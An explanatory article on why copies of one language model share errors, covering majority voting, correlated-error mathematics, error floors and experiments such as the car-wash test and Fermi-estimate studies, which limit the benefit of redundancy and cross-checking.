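# Shared errors among copies of one AI model and the limits of redundancy

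## What copies of a model share, and why redundancy needs independent errors

A large language model, the kind of AI program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can run in many sessions at once, and each session is called a copy, or instance, of the model. Every copy uses the same weights, which are the billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to a given text. All copies therefore tend to get the same questions wrong, and these mistakes are called shared errors. Shared errors limit redundancy, the practice of giving one task to several workers or components so that one can make up for another's failure.

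A question that circulated in early 2026 asks whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive, because the car has to be there. Opper, a company that sells access to many AI models through one interface, put the question to each of 53 models ten times, with no memory between calls. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that 33 of the models chose walking all ten times. One was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, so asking ten copies of it gave no better answer than asking one.

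Some other models gave different answers in different sessions. OpenAI's GPT-5 chose driving in seven sessions and walking in three, and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, split five to five. Five models, among them Anthropic's later Claude Opus 4.6, chose driving every time. This was a vendor's own test with few runs, and the question had spread because models failed it, so the count of 33 doesn't indicate how often copies fail together on ordinary questions. The test does show two kinds of error. Sonnet 4.5 had a shared error, while GPT-5's three misses were sampling noise, the part of the error that varies from one run of the same model to the next.

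### What copies share and what can differ

Copies of a model share its weights, so they also share the habits it picked up from its training data. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of commonsense puzzles, attributes the car-wash mistake to one such habit. According to this explanation, the model was trained on a vast number of examples in which nearby destinations are places to walk to, and this pattern overrides the fact, which it also learned, that a car wash needs a car.

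Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, found some support for this. They wrote 1,145 questions that each hide an impossible premise under distracting numbers, and the best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of them. Because they kept questions that made models fail, that figure doesn't show how often models fail in everyday use. More tellingly, when they asked models that had gone along with an impossible task about the underlying fact alone, the models could often supply it.

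Rewording the question does little to change a model's answer. In *The Model Says Walk* (2026), six of seven models preferred walking under all six phrasings of the car-wash question. The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving under all six. It had chosen driving only once in ten runs of Opper's test, which used a shorter distance and a different answer format, so even an answer that a model gives consistently can depend on the set-up.

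Copies can in fact differ in their prompt (the instructions they receive), in their context (the documents and earlier conversation in the session), in the tools they can use, such as a search engine, and in random sampling. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested how much the prompt and context matter, asking Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question 20 times in each of six set-ups:

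| Set-up | Right answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| No instructions | 0 |
| Told to act as an expert adviser | 0 |
| Adviser role, plus facts about the user, including where the car stands | 6 |
| Adviser role, plus an instruction to write out situation, task, action and result | 17 |
| Role, written-out steps and user facts | 19 |
| All of these plus background notes | 20 |

Jo thinks the instruction to write out the steps worked because it made the model state its goal before answering. The stated goal was about moving the car in all 17 successes and about moving the person in the three failures. So an error that every copy makes under one prompt can mostly disappear under another. This was a pilot by one researcher with one question, and the gain proved fragile. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), got 100 right answers out of 100 from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with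 the same instruction alone, but only 0 and 6 out of 20 with the instruction embedded in a longer production prompt. The instruction was a generic one borrowed from job-interview coaching, so people could use it without knowing about the trap, but twenty identical wrong answers would not have alerted anyone that it was needed.

People who run one prompt many times usually rely on random sampling to make the answers differ. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the program draws one. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At temperature 1 the draw follows the model's own probabilities, at lower settings it favours the most likely tokens more strongly, and at 0 it always takes the most likely one. At any temperature T above 0, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so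 that they add up to 1. If a model gives "walk" a probability of 0.9 and "drive" 0.1, the chance of "drive" falls to about 1% at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to 25% at 2, but "walk" remains more likely at every setting.

Longer answers leave more room for chance, since an early word can steer the rest of the reasoning, but the effect on accuracy can be small. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave four models with publicly available weights Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that nobody can look up. Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 increased the spread of ten copies' answers more than fourfold, but changed the error of their combined estimate by at most about 1%.

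### Why independent draws can still fail together

Copies of a model are independent in one sense. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) states a common modelling assumption, that each fresh call to a model is an independent draw from a fixed distribution of answers. Fortuna and Bertalanič checked something close to this. They split each answer's error into the model's average error on that question and a remainder specific to that run, and found that the remainders of two copies on the same team were almost uncorrelated.

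Every copy of a model draws from the same distribution, so if that distribution centres on a wrong answer, independent draws will cluster around that answer. If the true value is 1,000 and a model's estimates centre on 10,000, taking the mean or median of thirty copies' estimates gives a more consistent estimate near 10,000, because it reduces the random variation but not the average error.

When answers are text rather than numbers, separating shared errors from noise needs a different test. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent when the temperature-0 answer and fifteen further samples all mean the same thing and are wrong. Across nine models of different sizes, the larger ones made far fewer errors on which the samples disagreed, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. The largest had 72 billion weights, and newer,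 stronger models may differ, but the result is a reason not to assume that scale reduces shared errors as fast as noise.

### Three workers and a vote

Majority voting is the simplest way to use redundancy. Several workers answer, and the answer with more than half the votes wins. Suppose three workers are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, so that knowing one worker failed on a task doesn't help you predict whether another did. All three are right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.243. The majority is therefore right 97.2% of the time, and the error rate drops from 10% to 2.8%. If the three always err together, the majority is right 90% of the time, the same as a single worker.

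How much voting among copies of a model helps depends on how the model's errors are spread across questions. If a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, voting would help a great deal. Voting would do nothing for a model that always answers the same 90 questions out of 100 correctly and always fails the other ten, even though it would get the same score on a test that asks each question once. Real models fall between these two cases. Suppose every copy always fails on eight questions in 100 and errs at random on about 2% of the other 92. A single copy scores about 90, three copies voting score about 91.9, and a thousand score 92, the highest score voting can reach.

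Voting can also make matters worse. If a copy gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 70% of the time, a vote of three is right only 21.6% of the time, and larger votes are right even less often. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) uses the term "backfire" for this effect.

When wrong answers scatter, however, voting can find the right answer even if most copies are wrong. If each copy is right 30% of the time and spreads its other answers evenly over ten different mistakes, each mistake has only a 7% chance, so the right answer will get the most votes in a large enough group. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, uses a similar example to explain why voting over samples of one model, usually drawn at a temperature between 0.7 and 1.0, can raise accuracy. The benefit depends on how concentrated the mistakes are. *Reasoning Concentrates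 Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested this by drawing eight answers per question and measuring how often two wrong ones coincide. On 500 mathematics problems, the rate for the smaller of two Qwen3 models was 0.38 when it answered directly and 0.51 when the same model, with identical weights, reasoned at length first. Reasoning made the model wrong less often, but made its wrong answers more likely to agree.

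*Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) reports a real version of the three-worker case. Three runs of Google's Gemini answered questions about what a video implies without showing. Their majority answer scored 77.38 on average accuracy, compared with 78.54 for one plain call to the model and 80.22 for the best of the three runs. The gap of about one point between the vote and the plain call could be chance, but the vote did not improve accuracy. The paper's explanation is that two or more runs often misread the video in the same way, such as by counting the same person twice across two shots.

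### Redundancy and common-mode failure

Engineers met the same difficulty long before anyone ran copies of a language model. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. It carried two inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's attitude and movement, with one active and the other ready to take over. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the two had identical hardware and identical software, most of it carried over from the older Ariane 4.

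One routine in that software was useful only before lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. It converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit format whose maximum is 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number exceeded that maximum and the standby unit shut itself down. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit shut down for the same reason. The main computer then interpreted a diagnostic pattern from the failed active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

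A common-mode failure occurs when one cause makes several redundant components fail together. The Board traced the Ariane 501 failure to the programme's habit of planning for random hardware faults. A backup helps with those because a second unit is unlikely to break at the same time. But this fault was in the design, and it led to the shutdown of two units that still worked. A third identical unit would have shut down too. ESA's *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report* lists a review of how the rocket manages double failures among the measures that followed.

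Sampling noise in an AI model resembles a random hardware fault, and a shared error resembles a design fault. The comparison is slightly unfair to AI models, because two Ariane units with the same input had to fail alike, while copies of a model vary somewhat, so voting can correct some errors. Still, some advice on AI shows a bias similar to the one the Board described. *Homogeneous Redundancy*, a design pattern from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, runs identical AI components side by side and accepts a result only when they agree. CSIRO lists higher running costs and slower responses as drawbacks, but does not mention that the components may agree on a mistake. One of its examples is the pair of AI chips in each Tesla computer, which decide by consensus. This arrangement can catch a faulty chip, but if both chips run the same model on the same camera images, it cannot catch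 the model's misreading of an object.

### When more copies mean more reliability

*Scaling Sameness*, from the Gradient Institute, gives the example of three engineers sent to check a bridge. If they reach the same conclusion separately, their agreement counts as evidence, which assumes that each engineer's oversights are partly their own. Research on judgement gives this assumption some support. Fortuna and Bertalanič cite a 2008 study by Vul and Pashler in which averaging one person's repeated guesses helped less than averaging guesses from different people. Fortuna and Bertalanič compare a team of copies to the one person guessing again. If several copies approve a piece of work, an overseer may mistake repetition for independent confirmation.

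This matters more as the number of copies grows. In some arguments about advanced AI, a million copies of a model count as a million workers who can divide up the work and also check each other. Copies add output when they do different tasks, but when they do the same task, they add reliability only to the extent that their errors differ.

When a hundred copies of a model each translate a different document, shared errors do not reduce the number of translations, although an idiom the model misunderstands will be wrong in every document that contains it. If the copies instead all translate the same document, their combined translation is better than a single copy's only where their errors differ. Checking also depends on the copies making different errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents running on one model are prone to the same blind spots and so are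 less able to correct a faulty input from another agent. A copy that proofreads another copy's translation may catch a dropped sentence but will probably miss the misunderstood idiom.

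## The mathematics of voting when errors are correlated

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for asking many people instead of one comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician and philosopher. His jury theorem concerns a group that votes between two options, one of which is better. If voters err independently and each picks the better option with the same probability p, where p is greater than one half, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. According to *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020), Condorcet used this result to argue that wider participation makes correct decisions more likely.

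A proof in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) adds voters two at a time, which avoids ties. Two new votes can change the result only if the old majority was one vote wide. They correct a wrong majority if both are right and overturn a right one if both are wrong. If each voter is right with probability p, a correction is p/(1 − p) times as likely as an overturned right majority, so accuracy rises whenever p is above one half. With p = 0.6, going from three voters to five corrects a wrong majority 10.4% of the time and overturns a right one 6.9% of the time, raising accuracy from 64.8% to 68.3%. If p is below one half, the new votes are more likely to overturn a right majority than correct a wrong one, and the group converges on the wrong option as it grows.

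Adding voters can reduce the error slowly. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives an upper bound of e^(−2n(p − ½)²) on the probability that the majority of n independent voters, each right with probability p > ½, is wrong. If each voter is right 55% of the time, it takes about 1,400 votes to bring this bound down to one in a thousand. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that no rule makes fewer errors than the majority when voters are independent and equally able and both answers are equally likely beforehand.

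Copies of one model that receive the same prompt fit most of Condorcet's premises better than people do. On any given question, they all have the same probability p of being right, and each copy's answer is a separate random draw. The theorem therefore applies to them one question at a time. The majority of a large enough group will be right if p is above one half on that question and wrong if p is below it. A model's score on a whole test, say 83%, can't be used as p because p usually varies from question to question.

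### Independent on one question, correlated over many

*On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) notes that people's votes can become correlated because they talk to each other, rely on the same sources or vote strategically. The votes of a model's copies can be correlated without any contact between them. If one copy gets a question wrong, that is evidence that the model does badly on that question, so a second copy is more likely to get it wrong too.

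To put a number on this, score each copy 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and pick a question at random from some set. Let p̄ be the model's mean accuracy over the set. Each copy's score then has mean p̄ and variance p̄(1 − p̄). On a question where the chance of being right is p, two copies are both right with probability p², so over the whole set they are both right with a probability equal to the average of p². If their scores were independent over the set, this would be p̄². The gap between the average of p² and p̄² is the covariance of the two scores, and it is also, by definition, the variance of p across questions. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives the reason in one line: two attempts share only the success rate, so their covariance is the variance of that rate. Dividing by p̄(1 − p̄) gives the error correlation:

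ρ = Var(p) / (p̄(1 − p̄))

The correlation ρ between two copies' scores is the same whether 1 marks a right answer or an error. If p, the probability that a copy scores 1 on a question, is the same for every question, ρ is 0. If p is 0 on some questions and 1 on the rest, the copies never disagree and ρ is 1.

Suppose every question has two possible answers, and a model's probability p of answering correctly is 0.95 on 80% of the questions, 0.6 on 10%, and 0.1 on the remaining 10%. Its mean accuracy p̄ is 0.76 + 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.83. The variance of p is 0.759 − 0.83² = 0.0701. Dividing this by p̄(1 − p̄) = 0.1411 gives an error correlation ρ of about 0.50. Two copies are both wrong on 9.9% of the questions, compared with 2.9% for two independent voters with the same accuracy. When one copy errs, a second copy also errs 58% of the time.

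All of this assumes that the copies don't read each other's answers. Agents that debate or share a conversation are no longer independent even on a single question, so the formulas below would need changes to describe them.

### The effective number of votes

The vote share is the fraction of N copies that give the right answer. Its mean is p̄ whatever the size of the group, so adding copies can only change how widely it varies from question to question. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariances of all ordered pairs. With N copies there are N variances of p̄(1 − p̄) and N(N − 1) covariances of ρp̄(1 − p̄). Dividing the total by N² gives the variance of the vote share:

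p̄(1 − p̄)(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

If ρ is 0, the variance is p̄(1 − p̄)/N, which shrinks towards zero as N grows. If ρ is positive, the variance never falls below ρp̄(1 − p̄). The effective number of votes, n, is the number of independent voters that would have the same variance. Setting p̄(1 − p̄)/n equal to the expression above gives n = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), which approaches 1/ρ as N grows. In Aksu's example, a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to about ten independent ones. In the model above, ten copies give 1.8 effective votes, a hundred give 1.99, and no number of copies gives more than about 2.01.

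The effective number describes the spread of the vote share, but it does not determine how often the vote is right. Two independent voters who are each right 83% of the time, and who toss a coin when they disagree, are together right 83% of the time, the same as one voter. Unlimited copies of the example model are right more often than that when they vote, although their effective number is also about 2.

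The mean and variance of the vote share are enough to bound the majority's error, but the bound is loose. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) uses Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity falls far below its mean, to show that the error is at most v / (v + (p̄ − ½)²), where p̄ is the mean and v is the variance. For unlimited copies of the example model, the bound is 39%, while the true error rate is 10%.

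### Where the vote ends up

To find the true figure, look at each question separately. As the number of copies grows, the share of them that answer a given question correctly approaches p for that question. The majority is then right if p exceeds one half and wrong if p is less than one half. So over a set of two-answer questions, the accuracy of the vote converges to the share of questions on which p exceeds one half. In the example, this share is 80% + 10% = 90%. The copies' majority climbs towards it slowly:

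| Copies voting | Effective number of votes | Majority right | Majority right if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| 3 | 1.50 | 86.2% | 92.3% |
| 5 | 1.67 | 86.8% | 96.3% |
| 21 | 1.92 | 88.3% | 99.98% |
| 101 | 1.99 | 89.8% | over 99.99% |
| unlimited | 2.01 | 90% | 100% |

Nearly all the gain after the fifth copy comes from the questions that each copy answers correctly with probability p = 0.6, because it takes many votes to turn such a small advantage into a reliable majority. On the questions with p = 0.1, each added copy makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

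Shared errors also make a lopsided vote weaker evidence that the majority is right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) shows that for independent voters with a known p, the probability that the majority is right depends only on its margin d and equals 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d). Ten independent voters with 83% accuracy who all agree are wrong about once in eight million cases, while ten copies of the example model that all agree are wrong about once in fifteen. Almost all of the copies' unanimous mistakes come from questions with p = 0.1, on which ten copies agree on the wrong answer more than a third of the time.

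A positive correlation doesn't always keep the accuracy of a majority vote below 100%. A model with p = 0.95 on half of the questions and 0.6 on the other half has a mean accuracy of 77.5% and a ρ of about 0.18, so the effective number of votes never passes 5.7. The majority still converges to 100% because p exceeds one half on every question. The correlation only slows the convergence. With 21 copies, the majority is right 91% of the time, while 21 independent voters with the same mean accuracy would be right more than 99% of the time. A model with p = 0.3 on 12% of the questions and about 0.84 on the rest has almost the same mean accuracy and ρ, but its majority converges to only 88%. Aksu proves that, in general, voting has a positive error floor exactly when the factors the voters share can push their accuracy as a group below one half.

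A large enough ρ, however, guarantees a floor. Suppose p never falls below one half. Its variance is then greatest when p takes only the values one half and 1, and equals (p̄ − ½)(1 − p̄). Dividing this by p̄(1 − p̄) gives the largest possible ρ, 1 − 1/(2p̄), which is 0.375 for a model with 80% accuracy on two-answer questions. If ρ is higher than this limit, there must be questions on which most copies are wrong, but if it is lower, such questions may or may not exist.

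With more than two possible answers, the vote can also succeed when p is below one half, as in the earlier example of scattered mistakes. When p is above one half, no wrong answer can have a larger share, so the most common answer is always right with unlimited votes. *When More Sampling Hurts* concludes that, with more than two possible answers, the share of questions with p above one half is a lower bound on the accuracy of unlimited voting.

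### The one-factor model

The calculations so far need the value of p for every kind of question, which nobody knows exactly. A common shortcut is to assume a shape for the way in which p varies. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, use a Gaussian one-factor model, which gives each voter j a hidden score on each question:

Z_j = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × ξ_j

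Here U is a random number that all voters share on that question, roughly how well the question suits them, and ξ_j is voter j's own luck. Both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Voter j errs when Z_j falls below a threshold, which is set to give each voter the right overall accuracy. For 80% accuracy the threshold is −0.84, because 20% of a standard normal distribution lies below that value. The correlation between the voters' hidden scores, ρ, is called the latent correlation.

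With many voters, their individual luck averages out and only U matters. More than half of them are wrong when √ρ × U is less than the threshold, that is, when U is less than the threshold divided by √ρ. The error floor is the probability of this, Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ), where α is the accuracy of one voter, Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

At an accuracy of 0.8 and a latent correlation of 0.25, U must be below −0.84/0.5 = −1.68, and the floor is about 4.6%. At a latent correlation of 0.81, the cut-off is −0.84/0.9 = −0.94 and the floor is about 17.5%. So unlimited voting removes more than three quarters of a single voter's 20% error in the first case and an eighth in the second. Turkmen and colleagues prove that, if the two answers are equally likely to be correct, no method of combining the voters' answers can get below this floor. Li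 and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, derive the same expression. They also show that as the latent correlation approaches 1, a committee of any fixed size behaves like a single agent, whether it decides by majority, unanimity or any threshold in between.

Latent correlation is higher than the correlation between right and wrong answers, the ρ of the earlier formulas, because converting a score to right or wrong discards how close it was to the threshold. At 80% accuracy, a latent correlation of 0.25 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.13 between right and wrong answers, and 0.81 corresponds to about 0.57. Putting 0.13 into the floor formula in place of 0.25 gives a floor of about 1% instead of 4.6%. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, warns against this mistake and admits that an earlier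 version of the analysis contained it. The right procedure is to find the latent correlation that reproduces how often two voters err on the same question, as Turkmen and colleagues did.

The Gaussian model also has a positive floor for every latent correlation above zero. U can take any value, so the model always includes some questions on which nearly everyone fails. The floor is negligible at low correlations. With 80% accuracy and a latent correlation of 0.05, it is less than 0.01%. The assumed shape of the distribution of p matters more at high correlations. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a beta distribution for p instead. The distribution's parameters a and b fix the mean accuracy at a/(a + b) and the correlation of right and wrong answers at 1/(a + b + 1). For an accuracy of 80% and a correlation of 0.5, the beta model gives a floor of 16.9%, and the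 Gaussian model fitted to the same accuracy and correlation gives 16.5%.

That agreement reflects how similar the two curves are, and less regular patterns give different floors. If p is 0 on one ninth of the questions and 0.9 on the others, accuracy is again 80% and the correlation is again 0.5, but the floor is 11%. If p is 0.4 on a third of the questions and 1 on the others, accuracy and correlation are still the same, but the floor is 33%, which is worse than the 20% error of a single copy. A floor calculated from accuracy and correlation alone depends heavily on the assumed curve.

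### When every copy is wrong

A vote can return a wrong answer even when some of the copies have the right one. A better rule for choosing among the answers might pick the right one, but only if at least one copy has produced it. The error rate of any such rule therefore can't fall below the all-wrong rate, β, which is the share of questions on which every copy in the group is wrong.

Any rule that returns the answer of one member of the group has an accuracy of at most 1 − β, where β is the share of questions that every member gets wrong. The rule could be a majority vote, a router that sends each question to one model, or a judge that reads all the answers and picks one. When every member's answer is wrong, the answer that the rule returns is wrong too. A rule that picks a right answer whenever there is one would reach exactly 1 − β. The most any such rule can add to the accuracy of the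 best single member is therefore that member's error rate minus β. Chen gives this proof and notes that the bound was known in older work on combining classifiers.

The ceiling does not apply to rules that combine the copies' answers into a new one. If the true value is 10,000 and two copies estimate 8,000 and 12,000, both are wrong but their average is right. Likewise, a copy can sometimes merge the sound parts of two flawed proofs into a valid one.

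For N copies with the same prompt, β is the average of (1 − p)^N over the questions. In the running example, three copies are all wrong on 7.9% of the questions, so no chooser can exceed 92.1%, while the vote reaches 86.2%. With ten copies β is 3.5%, and with a hundred it is far below 0.1%. The ceiling for a chooser therefore rises almost to 100%, while the vote levels off at 90%. On the questions with p = 0.1, roughly ten copies out of a hundred have the right answer and the other ninety outvote them. More copies would help there only if something could recognise the right answer, such as tests for a program or a check of a calculation. If p is exactly 0 on some questions, even a perfect chooser gains nothing on them. A similar gap can appear when the voters are different models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the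 questions, but their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

The correlation between reviewers' errors also determines how much protection unanimity gives. Suppose an organisation accepts a proposal only if five reviewers all approve it, and each reviewer wrongly approves a quarter of the bad proposals. About one bad proposal in a thousand gets through if the reviewers err independently, but one in four gets through if they always err together. Li and Hai prove that the rate of false acceptance under unanimity rises steadily from the first figure to the second as the correlation increases.

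It would be convenient to calculate β from ρ, since pairs of voters are much easier to study than whole groups. Chen shows with a simple example that this is impossible in general. Let three voters, A, B and C, each be wrong half of the time. Toss one fair coin to decide whether A errs and another to decide whether B errs, and then choose one of these rules for C:

| How C errs | Each pair both wrong | All three wrong | Majority right |
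|---|---|---|---|
| When exactly one of A and B errs | 1/4 | 0 | 25% |
| By a third fair coin | 1/4 | 1/8 | 50% |
| When A and B are both right or both wrong | 1/4 | 1/4 | 75% |

In every row, each voter errs half of the time and any two voters are independent, so ρ is 0. Yet the chance that all three fail is 0, 1/8 or 1/4, depending on the row. The majority's accuracy also differs, and it is highest where all three fail together most often. In that row, C errs exactly when A and B agree, so the majority is wrong only when all three fail, and any other error is a single one that the other two voters outvote.

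Copies of one model can't produce such extreme patterns, because their errors on any given question are independent. If their ρ is 0, p must be the same on every question, and β takes its independent value. A positive ρ, however, doesn't determine β. The two models with 77.5% accuracy both have a ρ of about 0.18, but three copies are all wrong 3.2% of the time for the model whose p is 0.95 or 0.6, depending on the question, and 4.5% of the time for the model whose p is 0.3 or 0.84.

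The gap grows with the size of the group. Chen compares the Gaussian model with a common-shock model, in which all members fail together on a fixed share of the questions and err independently on the others. The earlier case in which every copy always fails on the same eight questions in 100 has this form, and β there can never fall below 8%. In a Gaussian model with the same accuracy and pairwise correlation, the chance that every member is wrong tends to zero as the group grows. This estimate is correct for a pair by construction, but for a large group it can be too low by any factor. The rate at which two copies fail together is therefore not enough to work out how often a thousand copies would all fail.

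### Earlier forms of the same mathematics

Software engineers had worked out much of this mathematics by the 1980s. To make critical programs more reliable, some of them proposed having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote, hoping the versions would fail independently. In a 1985 model of this practice, Eckhardt and Lee defined the difficulty of an input as the probability that a randomly chosen team's version fails on it. Because the teams work independently, the probability that two versions both fail on a given input is the square of its difficulty. Over all inputs, the probability of joint failure is the average of that square, which equals the squared mean difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty.

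The variance can't be negative, so two such versions fail together at least as often as independent ones would, and exactly as often only if all inputs are equally difficult. The effect can be large even for good programs. Suppose each version fails on one input in a thousand, but all the failures fall within the 1% of inputs on which a version has a 10% chance of failing. Both versions then fail on one input in 10,000, a hundred times the one in a million that independence would give. The same formula applies to copies of a model, with "question" in place of "input" and "copy" in place of "version", but difficulty has a different meaning. Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty is an average over everyone who might write the program, whereas copies of a model have a single author, so questions that are hard only for that model also count as difficult.

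In 1989 Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that use different methods, such as different programming languages or design techniques. Each method has its own difficulty for each input. The chance that versions from two methods both fail is the product of the methods' mean difficulties plus the covariance of the two difficulties. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so the versions can fail together less often than independent versions would. If one method fails 20% of the time on half of the inputs and never on the others, and the other method has the reverse pattern, each fails 10% of the time and they never fail together. Two independent versions with the same failure rates would both fail 1% of the time.

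Copies with the same prompt are all products of one method, so their joint failures can never be rarer than independence predicts. Copies with different prompts, documents or tools may count as different methods, and so may different models. The mathematical case for mixed groups is that failures of different methods can have small or negative covariance, though this depends on the methods and isn't guaranteed. Correlation also affects which models to choose. Turkmen and colleagues prove that if errors were independent, the best group of k models would be the k most accurate ones. With correlated errors, a somewhat weaker model that fails on different questions can improve the group more than another strong one.

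Clemen and Winkler, also in 1985, studied how much a decision-maker learns from the numerical estimates of several experts whose errors are correlated. If the errors are normally distributed with equal variance and every pair has correlation ρ, then n experts provide as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. This is the same formula as the effective number of votes, with the same limit of 1/ρ. It can be relied on more for estimates than for votes, because averaging has no majority threshold and the variance of the average directly measures the remaining error. However, the formula assumes that the experts have no common bias, and copies with a shared error violate that assumption.

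### What the formulas leave open

The mathematics doesn't determine the size of ρ, which depends on the questions as well as the model. For the example model, ρ is 0.50 over the whole set, 0.27 over only the hardest fifth of the questions, and 0 over only those with p = 0.95. Two researchers who study the same model with different tests can therefore report very different correlations and both be right. Latent correlations can also be much higher than the values used above to illustrate the floor. Li and Hai report a median of 1.00 for repeated runs of one model.

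If the answer key is wrong, every copy that answers correctly is marked wrong, which looks exactly like a shared error. According to the correction on the project's page, *CO · FAILURE* (2026), Chen's first estimate of β for one mathematics test came entirely from evaluation errors. This doesn't affect the proof of the ceiling.

The error floor, meaning the error that unlimited voting would leave, is harder to measure than the correlation ρ. Two runs per question are enough to estimate ρ, which depends only on the error rate and the share of questions on which both runs fail. But two runs give little evidence of whether a question's error probability p is above or below one half, since questions with p = 0.6 and p = 0.4 each produce a split result 48% of the time. Estimating the floor requires asking the same model the same questions many times.

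## Experiments that ask one model the same question many times

Asking a model the same question many times separates the errors its runs share from sampling noise. Each run is a copy with the same prompt, so these experiments give the most direct evidence of how much adding copies can help.

### 2.5 million estimates

Fortuna and Bertalanič ran the most detailed experiment of this kind. They used Fermi problems because the answers are numbers, so an estimate that is too high can cancel one that is too low, which wrong votes on a multiple-choice question can't do. Fifteen models with 3 to 72 billion publicly available weights answered 529 questions from a collection called realFP. Each model worked in teams of 2 to 30 copies, which received the same prompt and didn't see each other's answers. Across all team sizes, a typical model answered each question about 350 times, and the models together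 gave 2.51 million answers.

Fortuna and Bertalanič measured errors in orders of magnitude. If the true value is 1,000, an estimate of 10,000 has an error of +1 and an estimate of 100 has an error of −1. Depending on the model, a single copy's estimate was within a factor of about three of the true value on 12–34% of the questions and off by a factor of more than 100 on 30–63%.

They then wrote the error of each answer as a sum of three terms, μ + c + u. Here μ is the model's average error over all questions, c is the amount by which its average error on this particular question differs from μ, and u is specific to the run. All copies share μ and c. A team's answer was the geometric mean of its members' estimates, which on this scale is the same as averaging their errors. The average leaves μ + c untouched, and so does the median or any other rule that moves by a fixed amount when every answer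 moves by that amount. If A is the variance of c across questions and B is the average variance of u, a team of N copies has an expected squared error of

μ² + A + B/N

Only the last term shrinks as the team grows. The error correlation, ρ = A/(A + B), is the shared fraction of the variance, and noise makes up the remaining 1 − ρ. Across the fifteen models, ρ ranged from 0.79 to 0.99, with a median of 0.906. By the formula for the effective number of votes, thirty copies with a ρ of 0.906 are equivalent to 1.10 independent ones. Even unlimited copies would remove only the 9.4% of the variance that is noise, which would reduce the root-mean-square error by about 5%.

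The teams of thirty gained even less on the study's main measure, the mean absolute error with each error capped at five orders of magnitude. This error fell by a median of 1.7% and at most 5.4%, and for a 70-billion-weight Llama model the team did no better than one copy. To see what averaging could have achieved without shared errors, Fortuna and Bertalanič randomized the direction of each error in the same answers while keeping its size. With these randomized errors, teams of thirty would have cut the mean error by 74–79%.

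Dependence between teammates did not cause the shortfall. The researchers collected the answers in up to three batches per model, and some models' batches used different versions of the prompt. The errors of two teammates correlated at between −0.010 and +0.032 when measured against the average error on the question in the same batch. They correlated at up to 0.65 when measured against the average over all batches, because teammates also had the same version of the prompt. Real teams also did about as well as artificial teams assembled by drawing answers independently from the pool for each question. *When More Sampling Hurts* reports the same independence on mathematics problems, where a small Llama model made 256 attempts per problem in each of five sessions. Its success rate on a given problem hardly varied between sessions beyond what chance would produce, with an estimated correlation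 of 0.0007.

Fortuna and Bertalanič repeated the analysis on two other sets of questions:

| Question set | Questions | Median ρ | Effective number for 30 copies | Median error reduction | Largest error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| realFP | 529 | 0.906 | 1.1 | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| Science Olympiad estimates | 500 | 0.887 | 1.1 | 1.0% | 5.7% |
| Objects in containers | 15 | 0.763 | 1.3 | 2.1% | 21.7% |

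The 21.7% gain came from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on questions about how many objects a container holds. Its ρ there was only 0.19, so thirty copies were equivalent to about 4.5 independent ones. On realFP, the same model had a ρ of 0.84 and gained 5.4%. Fifteen questions are too few for a precise estimate, but the exception fits the formula, since averaging removed more of the error where noise made up more of it.

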